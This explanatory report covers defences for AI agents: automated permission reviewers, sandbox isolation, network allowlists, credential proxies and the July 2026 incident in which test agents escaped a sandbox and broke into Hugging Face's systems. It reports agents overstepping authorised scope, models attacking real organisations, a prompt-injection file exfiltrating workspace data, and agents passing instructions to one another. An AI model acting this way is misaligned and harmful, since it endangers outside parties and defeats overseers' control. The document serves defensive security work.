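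Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The comparison isn't randomised, and users choose their mode partly by how risky the work is. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more of these harmful actions even if both kinds of review were equally good.

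### When the user never stated the limit

Auto mode does much worse when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a cluster that also ran other people's jobs. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. The researchers say this rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side on purpose.

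Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the reviewer. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows by rule because programmers can usually review and undo them. But some of these files controlled the things the agent was supposed to manage. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored objects, it edited the list of objects instead. Among the actions it received, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

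In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues reused these tasks to find out why (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The reviewer in Claude Code approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code 80%, and the one in OpenAI's Codex 93%. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. For instance, the reviewers had no way to know that the user meant only their own files.

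The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying whose objects the agent could change, in which environment and for which project. The reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

A stronger reviewing model didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the model refused every request for the slower review, and the software treats no answer as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

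The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users will leave things out. This is still the most useful result for a developer, because it suggests a better time to involve the user. The owner of an office assistant may be very bad at spotting the one bad request in a thousand, but she can easily say at the start, "Only chase customers whose invoices are more than 30 days late, and only by email."

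### OpenAI's automatic review

Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The main difference is that Codex runs the agent in a sandbox and reviews only requests to go beyond it, for example to contact a blocked website or edit files elsewhere on the computer.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. Of the other 720, the reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way forward after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody.

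| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools |
| Evidence given to the reviewer | User's messages and agent's tool calls | The same, plus tool results and the agent's visible updates |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
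| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| When the agent must stop | Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | Three in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The error rates don't show which is better, because the companies used different cases and different definitions of a harmless action.

Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's can read tool results and occasionally look things up, though it doesn't receive the agent's private reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, reviewing models that were told the user's limits missed 60% of the wrongful job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. But Anthropic removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions, and the ones in that experiment contained none. OpenAI's testers did find ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands.

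Codex's reviewer also rates an action's risk separately from whether the user authorised it, and a low risk rating can outweigh missing authorisation. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them. Most of its explanations mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Accepting weak authorisation on those grounds may be sensible for changes to a scratch file, but it is a poor rule for changes to a colleague's work.

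OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a user can overrule a refusal. The user picks the exact action from a list, and the approval covers one retry of that action, not similar actions. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if company policy forbids the action.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

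### What should still go to a person

For ordinary commands, the evidence favours a reviewing model over a typical user clicking through approval prompts, but it doesn't show that a model beats a careful expert. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Its customers have chosen similar limits, according to Vorwerck, whose article promotes auto mode. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, lets agents code overnight but checks each review of a colleague's work before it goes out.

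A developer should ask a person to approve an action if it is hard to undo, if it affects somebody other than the user, or if only the user knows what they intended. The person must also be able to judge the action. The office assistant's owner can decide whether to email a new customer, pay a bill or phone someone in her cloned voice, but a reviewing model should check a Python script.

Few approval prompts currently give people much information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Hossain and colleagues propose that a prompt should quote the user's original restriction, state the exact action as software recorded it rather than as the agent describes it, explain the combined effect of that action and earlier steps, and link each claim to its evidence. If any detail changes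 after approval, the software should check again.

In a test with 80 volunteers, 20 people used each of four designs. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action. Adding the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps lowered this to 32.5%. The proposed design organised the same facts as the log around the action's consequence, and people using it approved 24.2%. The last improvement could easily be chance in a study this small, so the safest conclusion is that people need the facts and probably benefit from having them organised for them.

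Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the proposed design and 16 with the ordinary prompt. People also approved fewer legitimate requests with the proposed design, 85.8% compared with 91.7%. At 33 seconds each, a hundred requests would take 55 minutes, so this kind of prompt suits the few decisions that need a person.

The summary of consequences can also be wrong. The software that Hossain and colleagues built to detect violations caught 89.2% of them in a separate test. When it misses one, the user sees a reassuring prompt for a harmful action, which may be worse than seeing a bare command that at least looks suspicious.

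Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, finds out what a command does more directly, by running it in an isolated environment. It records which files the command changes and what it tries to send, then gives a reviewing model a short report. If the model refuses the command, Caper restores everything to its earlier state. Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks under auto mode and 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer, with both using the same OpenAI model. A person could read the same kind of report. But this method works only for effects that can be undone, so it can't test an email by sending it.

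For email, the prompt has to describe the effect in advance. If the office assistant is about to send a manager the whole payroll file, the owner can't see the problem from "Allow send_email?", but she can from "You asked to share one salary. This attachment contains everyone's." A phone call is harder because nobody knows beforehand what the assistant will say. She can approve the number, the purpose and the use of her voice, but not the words, so the limits on the assistant's access to data during calls are still necessary.

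## Sandboxes: isolating the code a model runs

The office assistant's owner can't judge whether a Python script is safe, and a reviewing model will let some dangerous scripts through. The developer can limit the damage by running scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, processes and networks the code can reach. Security researchers also use sandboxes to watch what suspicious software tries to do (Krzyzanowski, 2020, *Application Sandboxing*). Caper similarly used isolation to find out what a command would change.

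Permission rules allow or block requests, and they can get this wrong when a request doesn't show what the code will do. A sandbox limits what the code can do regardless of the request. If the payroll folder isn't in the sandbox, a script can't read it, whether the attempt is open, accidental or hidden in a line that no reviewer noticed.

An agent usually needs both a sandbox and finer rules about what it can do with the services it reaches. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, gives the example of an agent that handled gym reservations. Its limits covered which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox can keep an agent away from a booking system, but once the agent has access, only finer rules can stop it from cancelling someone else's reservation.

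### Four grades of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they handle access to the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network. Kernels are large and have bugs, some of which let a program do things the kernel should have blocked. Restricting what sandboxed code can request from the kernel of the host (the computer the sandbox runs on) leaves fewer of these bugs for the code to exploit.

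The lightest kind of sandbox restricts a single process, or running program. The operating system starts a script with a list of what it may access, and the kernel blocks everything else. Any program the script starts inherits the same restrictions. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux are common tools for this.

A container gives code its own set of files and its own list of running programs, so the code appears to have a computer to itself. The code's system calls still go to the host's kernel. Sharing one kernel makes containers efficient, but a single vulnerability can let code escape from a container, according to the documentation for gVisor, an open-source isolation project.

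gVisor's own software puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, intercepts the code's system calls, handles them itself, and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. To the host, the Sentry is just another ordinary program. Code that took control of it would still have to find a way from there into the host.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several simulated ones, isolates the virtual machine from the host. Even code that gains full control of that kernel controls only the simulated computer. This is the strongest of the four grades and the slowest to start. However, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that the overhead is often modest compared with the time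 an agent spends waiting for its language model.

| Grade | Shared with the host | Cost in speed and upkeep | Product that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on one process | The kernel, and any files the rules expose | Very little delay; separate rules for each operating system | Claude Code's built-in sandbox |
| Container | The kernel | A short start-up; a software image to build and keep patched | Claude Code's reference container for unattended work |
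| Substitute kernel | The kernel, through a limited set of calls | Slower system calls; occasional incompatible software | Code execution in Claude's web app |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, and any folders the user connects | Starting a whole operating system and keeping it patched | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant |

This ranking is based on how the designs work, since NVIDIA doesn't give measured escape rates. How a developer sets up a sandbox can matter more than its rank. For example, a container that holds only one spreadsheet protects the owner better than a virtual machine connected to her entire home folder.

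A developer can also restrict the programming language. Willison tested Monty, a cut-down version of Python with settings that cap a script's running time, memory and a few other resources. The caps appeared to work as advertised. Because Monty lacks parts of Python, it suits short calculations better than open-ended analysis.

### One script from start to finish

Suppose the owner asks which customers are more than 30 days late in paying, and the assistant writes a Python script to find out. The developer might handle the script as follows, though the limits here are invented for illustration.

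1. The application creates a new sandbox from a standard image that contains Python and a spreadsheet library. The sandbox has no network connection.
2. The application connects the invoices folder as read-only and adds an empty folder for results, the only place where the script may save files. The mailbox and the payroll folder aren't there at all, so a script that looks for them gets the same error as if they didn't exist.
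3. The script starts with 1 GB of memory, 500 MB of storage and 60 seconds to finish. It may start other programs, up to 20 at once, and they all share these limits.
4. The script reads the invoices, works out which are overdue and saves a list called overdue.csv.
5. The application copies out the list, sends the script's printed output back to the model and destroys the sandbox.

The limits on time and memory mostly guard against mistakes. A script with a faulty loop could run forever and slow down the owner's computer, but here the software stops it after a minute and returns an error to the model, which can try again. Limits that are too tight also block legitimate work, because a script that processes ten years of invoices may need more than 1 GB. Commercial services for software projects have higher limits. Deno Sandbox launched in February 2026 with up to 4 GB of memory, 10 GB of temporary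 storage and sessions of up to 30 minutes. When Willison had Claude Code's web version inspect its own environment, it reported four processors and 15 GB of memory.

Destroying a sandbox removes its temporary files, any programs still running, and anything a malicious script left behind to affect the next task. NVIDIA warns that long-lived sandboxes collect passwords, code from earlier projects and other material useful to an attacker. It recommends either creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding the sandbox regularly, for example every week for a virtual machine.

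In this example, the list and the printed output survive. The printed output goes to a model that also has an email tool, which runs outside the sandbox. If a customer hid an instruction in an invoice, the script could print it and the model could act on it. The application should therefore treat everything that comes out of the sandbox as untrusted text and give it the same labels as the invoices it came from.

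A sandbox also can't check whether the list is correct. A script that misreads a date and marks a paid invoice as overdue stays within every limit, and the assistant may then send an embarrassing reminder.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates code in three products. It used a different level of isolation for each, based partly on what that product's users can be expected to understand.

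In the web app, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. No code runs on the user's computer, so the user has nothing to approve. However, Claude can't work directly in the user's folders, and the container's files last for only one session. The remaining danger is to Anthropic's systems and other customers. Most of the security work before launch was conventional, such as configuring networks and setting up authentication between internal services.

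Claude Code has to work on a programmer's own machine, with the programmer's files and tools. It originally read files freely but asked before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Most users could read the commands, but approval fatigue set in within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures convenience, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

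Claude Code's sandbox also allows exceptions. A process outside the sandbox determines whether to apply the restrictions for each command, so a tired user can let a command run without them with a click.

Most of Cowork's users can't judge commands, so Anthropic wanted an always-on boundary and put the agent in a full virtual machine. The only folders visible inside it are Claude's settings folder and a workspace folder the user chooses. The user can make files read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletion, and company administrators can restrict which folders employees connect. At first the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception.

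Running the agent's loop inside the virtual machine made Cowork too fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept the code the agent writes inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. But the loop now runs outside the virtual machine, so a flaw in the loop's own software could do more harm.

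Anthropic's principle is to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. This principle explains Cowork's isolation better than Claude Code's. Professional testers in Anthropic's own study approved most of the dangerous commands, so being able to read a command is clearly not enough for effective oversight. Each product's needs probably mattered at least as much as its users' skills. A coding agent is of little use without the programmer's own tools, which are awkward to move into a virtual machine.

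The office assistant should follow Cowork's design because its owner can choose a folder sensibly but can't tell whether a particular script should get an exception.

### Limits the agent can't edit

A boundary is of little use if the agent can change it. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, recommends that the operating system enforce the limits. The application that runs the agent can inspect a command before starting it, but it can't monitor or control what the resulting program does next. Restrictions in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

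NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory: limits on network connections, a block on writing outside the workspace, and protection for the agent's settings files. The settings need protection because many agents load them from the project folder, and they can include commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit its settings can therefore loosen its own limits. NVIDIA says the agent must never change these files, even inside the workspace and even if the user approves, so a person has to edit them by hand.

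For other actions, NVIDIA suggests four levels:

- Company-wide blocks protect the most sensitive files, and no user can override them.
- The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, apart from settings files.
- Specific exceptions cover things the work requires, such as reading one particular key.
- The software refuses everything else unless the user approves it.

NVIDIA also says software should never remember an approval. If a user once lets an agent change a sensitive file for a good reason, a remembered approval would let an attacker change the same file later. This advice is sound for security but leads to more prompts, which NVIDIA warns people stop reading. It works only if the sandbox fits the job closely enough to make exceptions rare.

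The team recommends putting the whole application in the sandbox as well. Many products isolate only the commands an agent runs, leaving file editors and extensions' start-up scripts outside. If the office assistant's developer isolates Python but adds a separate tool for editing spreadsheets, that tool needs the same limits.

These recommendations draw on the team's experience attacking agents. NVIDIA doesn't report how much each control reduces successful attacks, so a developer with limited time can't tell from the guidance which ones matter most.

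### How sandboxes fail

Sandboxes can fail because someone set them up wrongly. In some tests of Claude's hacking skills, Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection on. The company later reviewed 141,006 test runs and, as Willison recounts, found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations, apparently believing they were part of the exercise. A developer should therefore test a sandbox from the inside. A short script can try to open a forbidden file and connect to an outside address, and the developer can rerun it after every update.

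The isolating software can also have flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough to contain an agent skilled at hacking. The firm was testing GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI restricts to vetted customers, so an office assistant is much easier to contain today. Containing one will get harder as ordinary models acquire the same skills.

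Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up well in its products, but components it had built around that software failed. Attackers have been testing the standard tools since long before agents existed, while only a few people may have reviewed a company's own additions. Small weaknesses can also combine. Researchers at Parameter Labs found several around the sandbox in which ChatGPT displays web pages it has written that together exposed users' private data. OpenAI fixed the problem.

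Code can also cause harm without leaving the sandbox, if a trusted program outside runs something it produced. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research by Pillar Security in which an agent wrote a file inside its sandbox and a trusted program outside later ran it. The office assistant's developer can reduce this risk by accepting only a plain table of figures from the sandbox and refusing file types that can contain commands. Programs should also not process a new project's files until the user has agreed to trust them. Anthropic fixed three flaws in Claude Code that let it process a project's files before the user had agreed.

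gVisor's *Security Model* warns that a sandbox can't replace a secure design. Code has no need to break out if a badly protected service on the host will do what it asks.

Customers often can't judge how well a sandbox avoids these failures. Willison complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account as an exception, and Anthropic has also published the code of Claude Code's sandbox for others to inspect.

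### What isolation hides from security teams

Large companies often install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't see what the agent was doing. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and the isolation that contains it also prevents the software from monitoring its activity. Everything in the virtual machine looks like a single process from the host.

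Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. An attack can be over within hours, so a security team that reads the logs the next morning may be too late.

Logs are also of little use if the agent can alter them. Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that developers should record an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't write, in a form that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

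A lighter sandbox protects less than a virtual machine but leaves its processes visible to the host's security software. Losing that visibility hardly matters for a script that runs for a minute without a network connection, but it matters much more for an agent that works in a virtual machine all day, especially one connected to company files.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

The debate over sandboxing intensified in the summer of 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mostly tries to judge between other people's arguments.

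The strongest argument for sandboxing is that the sandboxes that failed were badly built. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could have done the same kind of thing in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Haldar likewise blames a lack of basic engineering more than the model's goals. If they are right, companies can prevent most such incidents with methods they already know.

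Sandboxes also don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Alderson makes this point in *ai safety vs security* ("Detection is not containment"), citing Anthropic's admission that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. After Johann Rehberger got harmful code past Claude Code's auto mode, he and Willison concluded that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

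However, a sandbox is itself software, and models are getting better at finding flaws in software, so a sandbox that contains this year's models may not contain next year's. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that many people in AI safety also expect agents to learn to reason covertly. On this view, escapes will become more common and more damaging unless the models themselves have the right goals.

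Green raises a different problem that can arise without any agent escaping its sandbox. Agents in separate sandboxes found they could leave instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the other agents did. He calls this "the two halves of a worm": a message that takes over an agent, and an agent that will pass the message on. A worm is a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next. Personal assistants could spread such messages through email or shared documents. OpenAI has evidence that models will pass on self-replicating injections, though Green knew of no cases outside testing when he wrote.

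Giving each agent its own store, instead of one that several agents can write to, can close a hole in the isolation. This works for software packages, which agents don't need to share, but not for email, which is useful only because it connects people.

Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they don't think companies only need to apply thirty-year-old security techniques to agents. They argue that controlling more capable agents will take new research, tools that companies can easily use, and organisational changes to make sure companies use them. They expect extra money to achieve more in work on control than in work on the models' goals.

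The office assistant's developer can isolate the Python script almost completely, because it needs only a folder of invoices and a minute of computing time. Nobody can isolate the email tool in the same way, because a supplier's own agent may read whatever the assistant sends and act on it, and a sandbox around either agent doesn't control the messages between them.

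## Network access and credentials

The office assistant needs a network connection to send email but not to run its Python script. Outbound access, the ability of code or an agent to send data from its environment to other systems, needs a separate decision because most serious harm happens through it. For example, a script that reads the payroll file doesn't leak the figures unless it sends them to another system.

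A connection also lets mistakes affect people who had no part in the task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests that were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. In one, Claude published a malicious software package, believing that the public site it used was part of the exercise. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards against misuse for the test, but the same mistake would not have harmed anyone if the test had been offline.

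### Four levels of access

| Access | What the assistant could do | What it couldn't do | How data could still leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Total the invoices; draft letters from supplied files | Look anything up | In the results the application copies out |
| Cached copy of approved material | Read stored web pages; install stored software packages | Get today's exchange rate | Through the cache, if it passes requests on |
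| Allowlist of destinations | Get exchange rates from one bank; update one booking system | Follow a link to an unlisted site | Through anything an approved service lets it do |
| Open | Research a supplier it has never heard of | Nothing, as far as the network is concerned | To any address |

An agent without network access can still have the software it needs, because a developer can connect the environment during setup and disconnect it before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes this arrangement for the cloud version of Codex. Setup scripts run with full internet access and can install whatever the project needs. The connection is then off by default while the agent works.

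A cache can reduce prompt injection as well as leaks. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Securing Codex CLI* that Codex's cached search uses material OpenAI has already indexed, whereas live search can bring in any page, including one an attacker has just written. A cache offers much less protection if it also fetches pages on request. OpenAI's research environment had a "web cache" that could forward requests, and in May 2026 agents used it to create a repository on an outside site.

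Open access suits research on unfamiliar topics, but it means that only the model's own judgement and any remaining safeguards can prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cyber safeguards off. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

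Default network access varies, even within one company. The containers for OpenAI's shell tool have no outbound access until an administrator sets up an allowlist and the developer applies a network policy, but the sandboxes OpenAI hosts for its Agents API start with open access. GitHub puts its Copilot coding agent behind a firewall by default. Pluto Security tested Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, and found that its network controls worked well but customers had to turn them on. The sandbox could also reach some of Anthropic's own systems that weren't on the customer's allowlist. Developers should therefore check what a sandbox can actually reach.

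### How a proxy enforces an allowlist

A proxy is a program that passes requests between a sandbox and the internet. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes an arrangement that works roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the sandbox no direct route to the internet, only a connection to a proxy outside it.
2. Code in the sandbox asks the proxy to connect it to a named host, such as a bank's exchange-rate service.
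3. The proxy checks the name against the allowlist and refuses the connection if the name isn't there.
4. If the name is there, the proxy opens the connection, passes the traffic along and records the request.

Removing the direct route is essential because some ordinary programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. Without that route, their attempts fail.

A basic proxy can read the hostname of an encrypted request but not its contents, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. It also has to rely on the hostname that the code supplies, and Anthropic warns that code can sometimes use this to reach a host that isn't on the allowlist.

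A stricter proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again, so the sandbox must trust a certificate that the proxy controls. Cloudflare (2026) creates a new certificate authority for every sandbox and keeps its private key outside the sandbox. But the proxy can read everything that passes through it, including passwords, so it needs strong protection itself.

Once a proxy can read requests, it can apply finer rules. Codex, for example, can be set to allow only request types meant for reading. This would stop the attack in OpenAI's example, where a bug report includes an instruction to run a script that posts information about the project's code to a stranger's server. It wouldn't stop every leak, because a read request can carry stolen text in its URL. Even a DNS lookup can carry data out, so NVIDIA recommends sending lookups only to designated servers.

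Red Hat, a software company, describes rules that also depend on which program makes the request. OpenShell, an open-source sandbox it helps develop, can let the agent's main program contact GitHub but block a download tool from doing so. That would stop some hijacked agents, but not one that runs its script in an interpreter the rule permits, such as Python. Red Hat has tested that the system works with Claude but doesn't report how many attacks it stops.

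### What an approved address allows

Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its allowlist. Anthropic then received an outside report showing how an attacker could exploit this. In the attack it described, a file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace, and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it was going to an approved address.

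Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address approves everything an agent can do there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Cowork, for example, needed access to one address to call the model, but that address also accepted files for any customer's account.

To fix this, Anthropic put a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the credential issued for that session. The proxy rejects an attacker's key even when the request is going to the correct address. Anthropic couldn't easily make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other customer's software.

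Anthropic could make this fix because it knew which credential belonged to the session. A developer who relies on someone else's storage or mail service needs a similar check for each service, which takes more work than adding a name to a list.

Codex's optional ready-made list for software development allows access to about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. Developers need many of these for downloads, but anyone with a GitHub account can also publish files there. Combining the list with the read-only option is much safer than using it alone. Developers can also start with an empty list and add only the addresses a project needs, though this takes some trial and error.

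### Keeping credentials from the agent

Agents often need passwords or keys to use other services. Keeping a key in secure storage doesn't protect it if the developer later copies it into the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code written by the agent can then read the key.

An alternative to putting credentials in the sandbox is to have a proxy add them after the request leaves it. With OpenAI's vaults, code in the sandbox sends a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real secret if the destination is approved. If an injected instruction makes the agent print its key, the agent prints only the placeholder. Claude Managed Agents work in a similar way, and Anthropic lets the customer choose which hosts may receive each secret.

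OpenAI uses one list to set which hosts the sandbox can contact and another to set which hosts can receive a particular secret. An assistant might need to reach a bank's exchange-rate page and the company's accounting service, but only the accounting service should receive the accounting key. With a single list, the proxy could send the key to either.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic, Claude Code sent a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. If the file had contained only placeholders, the recipient would have gotten nothing useful. Keeping real keys away from the agent also prevents the prolonged misuse that stolen keys allow.

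But an agent can misuse a credential without seeing it. If the accounting key permits deletion, a hijacked agent can ask the intermediary to delete every invoice, and the intermediary will add the key to that request too. The key should therefore permit as little as possible. NVIDIA also recommends short-lived credentials, issued when a task needs them, over permanent ones.

Placeholders don't work for tasks such as signing a document, where the calculation needs the real key. OpenAI recommends that the developer's application keep the key and offer signing as a separate tool. The same approach suits the assistant's email.

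### Sending mail without the password

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Alice the contract summary. The developer could handle the call as follows:

1. The model calls send_email with Alice's address and the summary. The call contains no password.
2. The application passes the call to a small mail service outside the sandbox.
3. The mail service checks that the session is still active, that Alice is in the company directory, and that the data labels allow her to read the summary.
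4. If the checks pass, the service gets a credential from secure storage and adds it to the request to the mail provider. The credential permits sending but not reading mail or changing the account's settings.
5. The service tells the model whether the message went out. It removes the credential from any error message first.

A hijacked assistant can't steal the mail password because neither the model nor the sandbox ever has it. It could still try to send the contract to a stranger, so the mail service checks the recipient before using the password.

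If a separate mail service sends the message, the Python sandbox can stay offline and the developer has only one kind of request to check. If the developer instead puts the mail provider's address on the sandbox's allowlist so that a script can send the message, the script might also reach an attacker's account at that provider, as in the Cowork case.

### The July 2026 incident and its remedies

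In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in a sandbox with no direct internet connection reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's, through a shared service meant for installing software. Anyone setting a network boundary therefore has to account for every service the sandbox can reach and every system those services can reach in turn.

One of several remedies in OpenAI's technical report on the incident is to stop sharing credentials. Many of the research environments had used the same credential for the software service. Separate credentials limit what each agent can do and allow one to be revoked without disrupting the other agents. But OpenAI had already removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July, after an earlier compromise of the service. It also blocked the weaknesses it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day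 through a different flaw.

OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and another around the larger group of machines it runs on. Two layers help greatly only if they fail for different reasons. If they fail independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a shared weakness defeats both with probability $c$, the chance that both fail is

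$$c + (1-c)\,p_1 p_2$$

Suppose each of the two layers has a 1% chance of failing. If they share no weakness, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If there is also a 0.5% chance that a shared weakness makes both fail, they fail together about once in 200. A common administrator account or piece of software could easily be that weakness, so OpenAI also wants to prevent agents and compromised services from changing the network rules.

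As the third remedy, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services. High-risk work can no longer have direct or indirect internet access, and can use only a cached service where a task needs it. This will make some tests less realistic, but a task that needs only a few known packages doesn't need a service that can contact arbitrary sites.

These changes are a sensible response to what went wrong, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work. OpenAI doesn't report any tests of the new layers against a similar attack. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, independently investigated the models' behaviour but did not review OpenAI's planned remedies.

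### Noticing and stopping a running agent

Agents had used the software service to reach the internet by 26 May, and an internal team saw some unauthorised access around that time. The access that led to the Hugging Face break-in began on 8 July, and the agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, so an effective response by 10 July would have come before the break-in. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in on 20 July.

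Part of the delay came after staff had noticed the activity. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation that was misusing the software service, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. An alert is of little use if the person who receives it doesn't recognise the danger or isn't expected to act.

OpenAI now pages someone at any hour for the most serious alerts, and expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building tools to stop whole groups of tests at once and to end a test automatically if nobody responds. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. However, OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and in September 2026 Anthropic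 warned that monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

Deployed agents need logs that connect an action to its cause. OpenAI can export records of Codex users' prompts, approvals and tool results, along with the connections its proxy allowed or refused. A refused connection is a particularly useful warning because it means something tried to cross the boundary. But Anthropic notes that after an injection succeeds, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request.

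Stopping an agent takes more than closing its window. Closing the stream of updates from one of OpenAI's hosted sandboxes leaves the task running. Deleting a credential from a vault doesn't stop a running session either, and it doesn't cancel the key with the service that issued it. Software for stopping the office assistant should:

- end the agent's session and any programs it started
- block its outbound connections
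- cancel its credentials with the services that issued them
- cancel messages and calls that are waiting to go out

Blocking the network first is often wise, because it prevents further harm while preserving evidence. Cloudflare lets developers change a sandbox's outbound rules without restarting it. The mail service should also refuse requests from a stopped session, in case some part of the agent is still running.

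### Does a test without safeguards matter for products?

OpenAI ran the July tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, so the incident may reveal little about those products. The company offers some evidence for this. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software used in production reduced the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure around them more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

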